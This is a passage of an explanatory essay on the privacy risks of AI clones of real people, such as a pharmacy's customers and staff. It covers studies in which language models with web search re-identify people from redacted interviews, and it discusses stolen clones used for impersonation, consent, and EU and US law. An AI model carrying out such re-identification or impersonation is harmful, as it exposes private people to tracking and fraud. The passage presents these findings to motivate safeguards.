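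Clone runs may not be independent. If 100,000 runs use only 500 profiles, many of them repeat nearly the same conversation. Even with 100,000 different profiles, the same language model writes all the messages, so a gap in its vocabulary or behavior affects every run. Human trials may not be independent either if 40 people each do five of them.

During the first months of use, the chain could have a pharmacist check every order before it goes out, instead of counting injuries among 3,000 customers. If the pharmacist finds no dangerous dose in 3,000 independent orders, and would have noticed one, the rule of three puts the rate of dangerous doses for customers like these below about one in 1,000.

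## Privacy, consent and misuse of clones

In the pharmacy example, the chain uses its own records to build clones of real customers for the paired trials. Walter's clone therefore contains his prescriptions, his complaints and perhaps things he told the pharmacist in confidence. These data carry different risks at different stages of the clone's use.

| Stage | Risk | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
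| Collection | The data expose other people | Walter's interview covers his daughter's divorce | Ask only what the test needs and leave out other people |
| Storage | Someone works out whose record it is | A leaked interview has no name on it but describes Walter's unusual hobby | Store names separately and rewrite identifying details |
| Model or prompt | The model infers things he never disclosed | It concludes from his messages that he drinks | Keep guesses out of the profile and let him correct it |
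| Output | The clone repeats a confidence | It mentions his depression, and a contractor reads the transcript | Plant invented secrets to check for leaks, and keep scores instead of transcripts |
| Sharing | Others use the clone for a new purpose | A sales team tries out pitches on it | Let outsiders run approved tests without receiving the clone |
| Deletion | The clone outlives his consent | He withdraws, but a copy stays in a backup | Record every copy and give each an expiry date |

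Walter can agree to share his own story, but he can't consent on his daughter's behalf.

### Why removing names isn't anonymization

Data are anonymous only if nobody can reasonably work out whom they describe. Removing names is often not enough, because a few ordinary facts can single someone out. Suppose Walter's town has 150 men aged 71. If one in 15 of them takes warfarin, ten are left, and if one in ten of those keeps bees, only Walter is left. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that postcode, birth date and gender alone can identify 87% of Americans.

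Matching such facts to a person used to take an investigator hours. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the direct identifiers, and had a language model with web search try to identify each person. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per profile. People who link to their LinkedIn profile aren't trying to hide their identity, so the rate for most anonymous users is probably lower.

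Interviews like those behind Park and colleagues' clones carry the same risk. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked professionals how they use AI, with some details redacted. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found 24 among them in which scientists mentioned published work, and used language models to trace six of the 24 to specific publications. Some of these publications were theses, which have only one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

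Nobody outside Anthropic knows who the participants were, so such studies can't measure how many people they missed. Wen and Li (2026) therefore generated 822 interviews for *AgentDoxx* from the public webpages of real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. They removed names and other direct identifiers, then tested 15 combinations of models and settings. The five most accurate combinations identified 47% to 48% of the people. Without web search, three openly available models still identified 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training.

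Wen and Li then tried several protections on 143 of the interviews.

| Protection | Text changed | Average share identified |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the first redaction | 0% | 75.1% |
| Software masks names, places and similar terms | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| The same, followed by paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| A trained model finds identifying passages, which are then cut | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| False details replace true ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

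After the software masked names, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the 143 interviews. The sample included only interviews that at least one model had already identified, so this figure isn't the risk for an average interview. Everyone in the study also had a public webpage, which Walter may not have.

False details gave the best protection in the table, but they can ruin a clone. If the chain replaces Walter's warfarin with a harmless vitamin, his clone can no longer test whether the chatbot asks about blood thinners.

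Careful rewriting can preserve more of an interview's content. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) used language models to find the identifying details in an interview, rewrite them, and check both the remaining risk of identification and the loss of content. They started with 53 of Anthropic's interviews that a model had linked to a person or a small group. Masking names left 26 to 40 of them identifiable, depending on the attacking model, while the new method left zero to seven. It kept 72% to 76% of the information the researchers wanted to preserve.

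The missing quarter may matter most for building a clone, since unusual details distinguish Walter from other men his age. A stronger model may also identify people whom today's models miss, possibly when it is too late to withdraw a published interview.

### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a result, so its protection doesn't depend on which model an attacker uses. A procedure $M$ that involves some randomness satisfies it if

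$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of possible results $S$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. With $\varepsilon = 1$, Walter's data can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. With $\varepsilon = 10$ the factor is about 22,000, which guarantees very little.

A common way to meet the definition is to add random noise to the result. Suppose the chain wants to know what share of 200 customers mention their medicines without being asked, so it can give its invented personas realistic habits. One customer can change this share by at most half a percentage point. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the standard method adds a typical error of 0.7 points, which the chain can easily accept. With only 20 customers, the typical error would be 7 points.

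For an individual clone the cost is far higher. The dataset is now Walter's record alone, and $D'$ can be anybody else's. The definition then requires his clone to behave almost like everyone else's, which defeats its purpose. If the clone stores one yes-or-no answer, the answer can be correct with a probability of at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}},$$

or 73% at $\varepsilon = 1$. If the same total has to cover 500 such answers equally, each gets $\varepsilon = 0.002$ and is correct 50.05% of the time. The clone might as well toss a coin for each.

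Some methods instead rewrite a text one token at a time and give a guarantee for each token. Li and colleagues included one in their comparison, with $\varepsilon$ between 10 and 140 per token. Even at 10, the guarantees for a 100-token message add up to $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$. Li and colleagues also warn that strong noise often makes a text less coherent and less useful for research. Differential privacy is therefore much better suited to models of groups than to copies of individuals.

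### What the clone itself reveals

An outsider who never sees Walter's interview may still learn a lot about him from the file a model uses to imitate him. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (*When Agents Learn to Be You*, 2026) studied "persona skills", which summarize a person's past conversations so that an AI agent can act like that person. They invented 50 people and generated 7,500 messages from them. Three models then summarized each person's conversations in three different ways.

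As scored by a judge model, the summaries reflected 55% to 66% of the traits in the original profiles. They captured 86% to 92% of the communication-style traits. With GPT-5.4, they captured only 2% to 19% of demographic facts such as age and birthplace. A company that checks a clone's file only for such facts would miss most of what the file reveals.

These figures probably overstate the risk from ordinary chats, because the researchers generated the messages to reflect the profiles. Some traits would also match by chance. But the study shows that personality is hard to remove from someone's messages. When the researchers rewrote the messages in a neutral style before GPT-5.4 summarized them, the share of communication traits that appeared in the simplest kind of summary fell from 92% to 67%, while the share of personality traits fell only from 76% to 70%.

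Researchers sometimes publish the persona prompts they build from real people's data. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which tests whether models can simulate people's privacy choices, copies details from earlier studies into its persona prompts word for word. Its appendix prints five completed prompts, each from a real participant. This helps others repeat the test, but it puts each participant's answers in one place.

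Testers can use invented secrets to check for leaks. *Got a Secret?* (2026) gives each of 2,533 simulated agents an invented private profile of about 97 facts, so that researchers can recognize any that appear in a conversation. The pharmacy chain could add a fictitious allergy to each clone and search the transcripts for it.

Inferred traits need their own safeguard because the person being cloned may not know that their file includes them. If a model guesses that someone drinks, the guess can harm that person whether or not it is right. *AI YOU Town* (2026), which describes a digital-twin system, recommends that developers filter sensitive or weakly supported traits, treat them as uncertain, and give users control over them.

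### Does consent to sharing data cover simulation?

Suppose Nadia lets researchers use an interview about her depression. They build a clone of her from it and put the clone through 1,000 simulated suicidal crises with an untested chatbot, even though she would have refused to take part in even one herself.

Nadia's consent arguably doesn't cover this use of her clone. In an interview, she chooses what to tell others, but a clone also produces claims about what she would do in situations she has never faced. Accurate claims may reveal something she wanted to keep private, and wrong ones attribute words and choices to her that aren't hers. Normally she could prevent both by declining the experiment, but the clone is used in it anyway.

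Researchers routinely draw conclusions from interviews, and few people would demand separate consent before a psychologist used Nadia's transcript to guess how she would react in a crisis. But a clone answers in her voice, as often as anyone likes, and leaves records that others may mistake for her own words. The objection to simulating her is strongest when people can link those records to her, and weaker when researchers report only an average over hundreds of clones and delete the transcripts.

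Anthropic's interviews show how expectations of privacy can differ. According to Li, the interviewer told participants from the general workforce that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. In response to Li's findings, Anthropic said that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as a courtesy. Even if that consent was valid, permission to publish an interview doesn't settle whether anyone may build a clone from it.

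Brooke makes a broader, feminist critique. In the study that cloned more than 10,000 social media users, an ethics board considered consent unnecessary because the posts were public. Brooke objects that a clone simulates the person's agency as well as storing their posts. Feminist theories describe agency as depending on relationships and power. For example, people say different things to friends than in public, so a clone built from public posts presents one side of a person as the whole. Brooke also argues that taking data without consent does the most harm to groups that already have little power, and that keeping a clone after a deletion request denies people the right to be forgotten.

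She therefore wants consent to be continuous. A dashboard would tell people when researchers use their data and what they found, and would let them withdraw from future studies. People could also donate data to community-run repositories that serve only non-commercial research.

The main reply is that tests with clones spare people harm. This is a good reason to simulate a crisis, but not to copy Nadia, because an invented persona with the same symptoms protects people just as well. To justify cloning her, researchers would have to show that her data make the test more accurate. In the Funhouse Mirrors study, hundreds of personal answers added almost nothing to accuracy on new questions.

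If they can show this, they should ask her about simulation separately. The consent form could list the kinds of situations, such as shopping or a medical crisis, and let her agree to some and refuse others. It should also say who may run the clone and when they will delete it.

### Employees

Nadia can refuse to be cloned without losing anything, but the pharmacist who approves the chatbot's orders may worry that refusing would put her job at risk. Her clone would also need a record of her real decisions, including the dangerous orders she missed. Her employer could use the same record in her next appraisal.

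Reporting only team averages may not protect an individual pharmacist. Suppose four pharmacists miss 20% of dangerous orders on average, and after one leaves, the other three average 15%. If they all reviewed the same number of orders and the remaining three's rates didn't change, anyone who sees both averages can work out that the pharmacist who left missed $4 \times 20 - 3 \times 15 = 35\%$. Differential privacy helps little with such a small team, because at $\varepsilon = 1$ the noise would typically be about 35 percentage points.

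An employer can reduce the pressure to take part by having an outside organization collect the data and keep managers from learning who took part. The employer should also rule out using the data in appraisals or dismissals. Instead of cloning a real pharmacist, testers could invent one whose error rates come from a large group across many pharmacies.

Some companies want clones of employees for everyday work as well as for tests. Gelfand, Kropotov and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro analyze these "employee digital twins", which can answer coworkers' questions or make decisions on an employee's behalf. They report that companies already use systems that capture a person's knowledge and writing style, but that twins that imitate decision-making are still uncommon. They warn that it is often unclear who owns a twin and what the employee has agreed to, and that the twin may keep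 running after the employee leaves.

A twin that talks to colleagues may also change the person it copies. Liu and colleagues interviewed 32 social media users about possible clones of themselves and their friends, and found that users tended to adapt to their clones to avoid awkward differences. The clones in the study were mostly hypothetical, but an employee whose manager prefers her twin's politer emails could face similar pressure.

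### What a thief could do with a clone

An attacker who steals a clone can use it to imitate the person it copies, or to find out what would deceive that person. Imitation depends mainly on communicative fidelity. Rehearsing a deception requires decision fidelity, because the clone has to fall for the same things as the person.

The evidence so far suggests that using a clone to imitate someone is a more immediate danger than using it to rehearse deceiving them. Xiang and colleagues found that agents with a persona file answered 43% to 56% of questions about the person correctly. With GPT-5.4, the file also closed 19% to 31% of the gap in word choice between an agent that knew nothing about the person and one with the full profile. The imitation is far from perfect, but it might be enough for a short message. Clones are much worse at predicting an individual's choices, which makes them unreliable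 for rehearsing a deception.

Gelfand and colleagues argue that stealing an employee's twin would be worse than stealing a password, because a person can't reset the way they write and think. An attacker could also corrupt the data behind a twin or make an unauthorized copy. The analysis comes from a security vendor that sells protection against such threats. They say no compromise of an employee twin has been publicly documented. Their real cases involve other methods, such as the deepfake video call that cost the engineering firm Arup about $25 million in 2024. These cases make the threat plausible but don't show how common it will be.

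A test clone doesn't need access to real email or ordering systems, so companies can limit the damage from misuse by never giving it that access. Employees should confirm unusual requests through a separate channel, even if the message sounds exactly like a colleague.

Hidden markers can help an owner recognize a stolen clone, but not reliably. Xiang and colleagues planted an unusual habit in conversations and checked whether it appeared in the persona files made from them. With GPT-5.4, it appeared in 96% to 100% of the files made by two of the three methods, but only 30% to 40% of those made by the third.

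### The law in December 2026

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers text as well as voices and faces. It defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, for example to predict their health, preferences or behavior. A clone that predicts what a particular person would do fits this definition closely.

Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, which include data about health, religion and political opinions. A company may use such data only under specific exceptions, such as explicit consent. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that even a customer's online order for pharmacy medicines counts as health data. The GDPR also restricts using data for a new purpose. If Walter withdraws his consent, the chain generally has to delete the data unless it has another legal basis for keeping them.

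The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, but whether data are anonymous depends partly on how much time, money and technology it takes to identify someone. When a search costs a few dollars, removing the name from a detailed interview is hardly enough to make it anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considers employees' consent unlikely to be freely given in most cases, so an employer would usually need another legal basis for cloning the pharmacist.

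The EU AI Act adds fewer requirements for a clone that only talks to a chatbot. Its transparency rules require that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, so they matter once a pharmacist's clone answers her colleagues. Its rules on labeling deepfakes cover images, audio and video. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate workers or assign tasks based on workers' behavior or personal traits, and this could include a clone used for appraisals. The main duties for high-risk systems have not taken effect yet.

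In the US, health-privacy law already limits what a pharmacy may do with patient records. The proposed NO FAKES Act would let everyone control computer-generated replicas of their voice and visual likeness, according to Mondaq's *Senate Committee Advances Bill To Protect Name, Image, Likeness And Voice*. It has exceptions for uses such as news and parody, and for non-commercial research at accredited nonprofit educational institutions. The bill wouldn't cover a text-only clone, but it would matter to the pharmacy chain if the chain gave Walter's clone his voice to test a telephone service.

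Radio Ink's *Senate Panel Advances NO FAKES Act to Protect On-Air Voices* (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act without opposition on June 18, 2026, although three Republican senators raised free-speech concerns. The full Senate doesn't appear to have voted on it since. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3 (Goldberg, *Senate Passes Ali Revival Act by Unanimous Consent*), its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

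For a text-only clone of Walter used inside a company in the EU, the GDPR is therefore the main constraint.

### Choosing safeguards

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it leaves open | Cost to testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented personas | Exposure of a particular customer | Details copied from real records | No predictions about particular customers |
| Aggregate models | Singling out one person in a large group | Small groups and comparisons over time | Unusual customers disappear into the average |
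| Controlled access | Copying and unapproved uses | Leaks through repeated questions, or misuse by the host | Outsiders have more trouble checking the work |
| Expiry dates | Forgotten or outdated clones | Copies that others have already taken | Testers have to collect data again |
| Audit logs | Misuse that nobody notices | Harm done before anyone reads the log | Someone has to review logs that may themselves be sensitive |

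Invented personas are the safest place to start, provided they aren't based on real people. The interviews in Wen and Li's study were synthetic, yet models could often identify the real people behind them. A collection such as MatrAIx, which draws some of its personas from real biographies and reviews, needs to be checked for identifiable people before release.

For clones of real people, controlled access offers more protection than a promise not to misuse a downloaded file. Wen and Li haven't released their interviews or the interviewees' names, and they are designing a service that would run approved evaluations for other researchers. A collection of clones could work the same way. A developer would submit a chatbot, the host would run the conversations, and the developer would receive only total scores. The host should limit repeated tests and refuse free-form questions, since anyone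 could learn many traits by questioning the persona files in Xiang and colleagues' study.

Access rules should also limit what a clone can be used for. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier idea for a "human digital thought clone", which would let advertisers predict and influence each consumer. A pharmacy chain that built Walter's clone to test for dangerous advice shouldn't later use the clone to find the sales pitch he is least able to resist.

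An expiry date also makes tests more accurate, because a clone made before Walter started taking warfarin no longer represents him. Deletion is easiest if his data are only in a prompt, because the chain can delete the prompt, its backups and the transcripts. If it has trained a model on his conversations, it may have to retrain the model without them, so it should keep personal data out of the training set unless a prompt can't produce a good enough clone.
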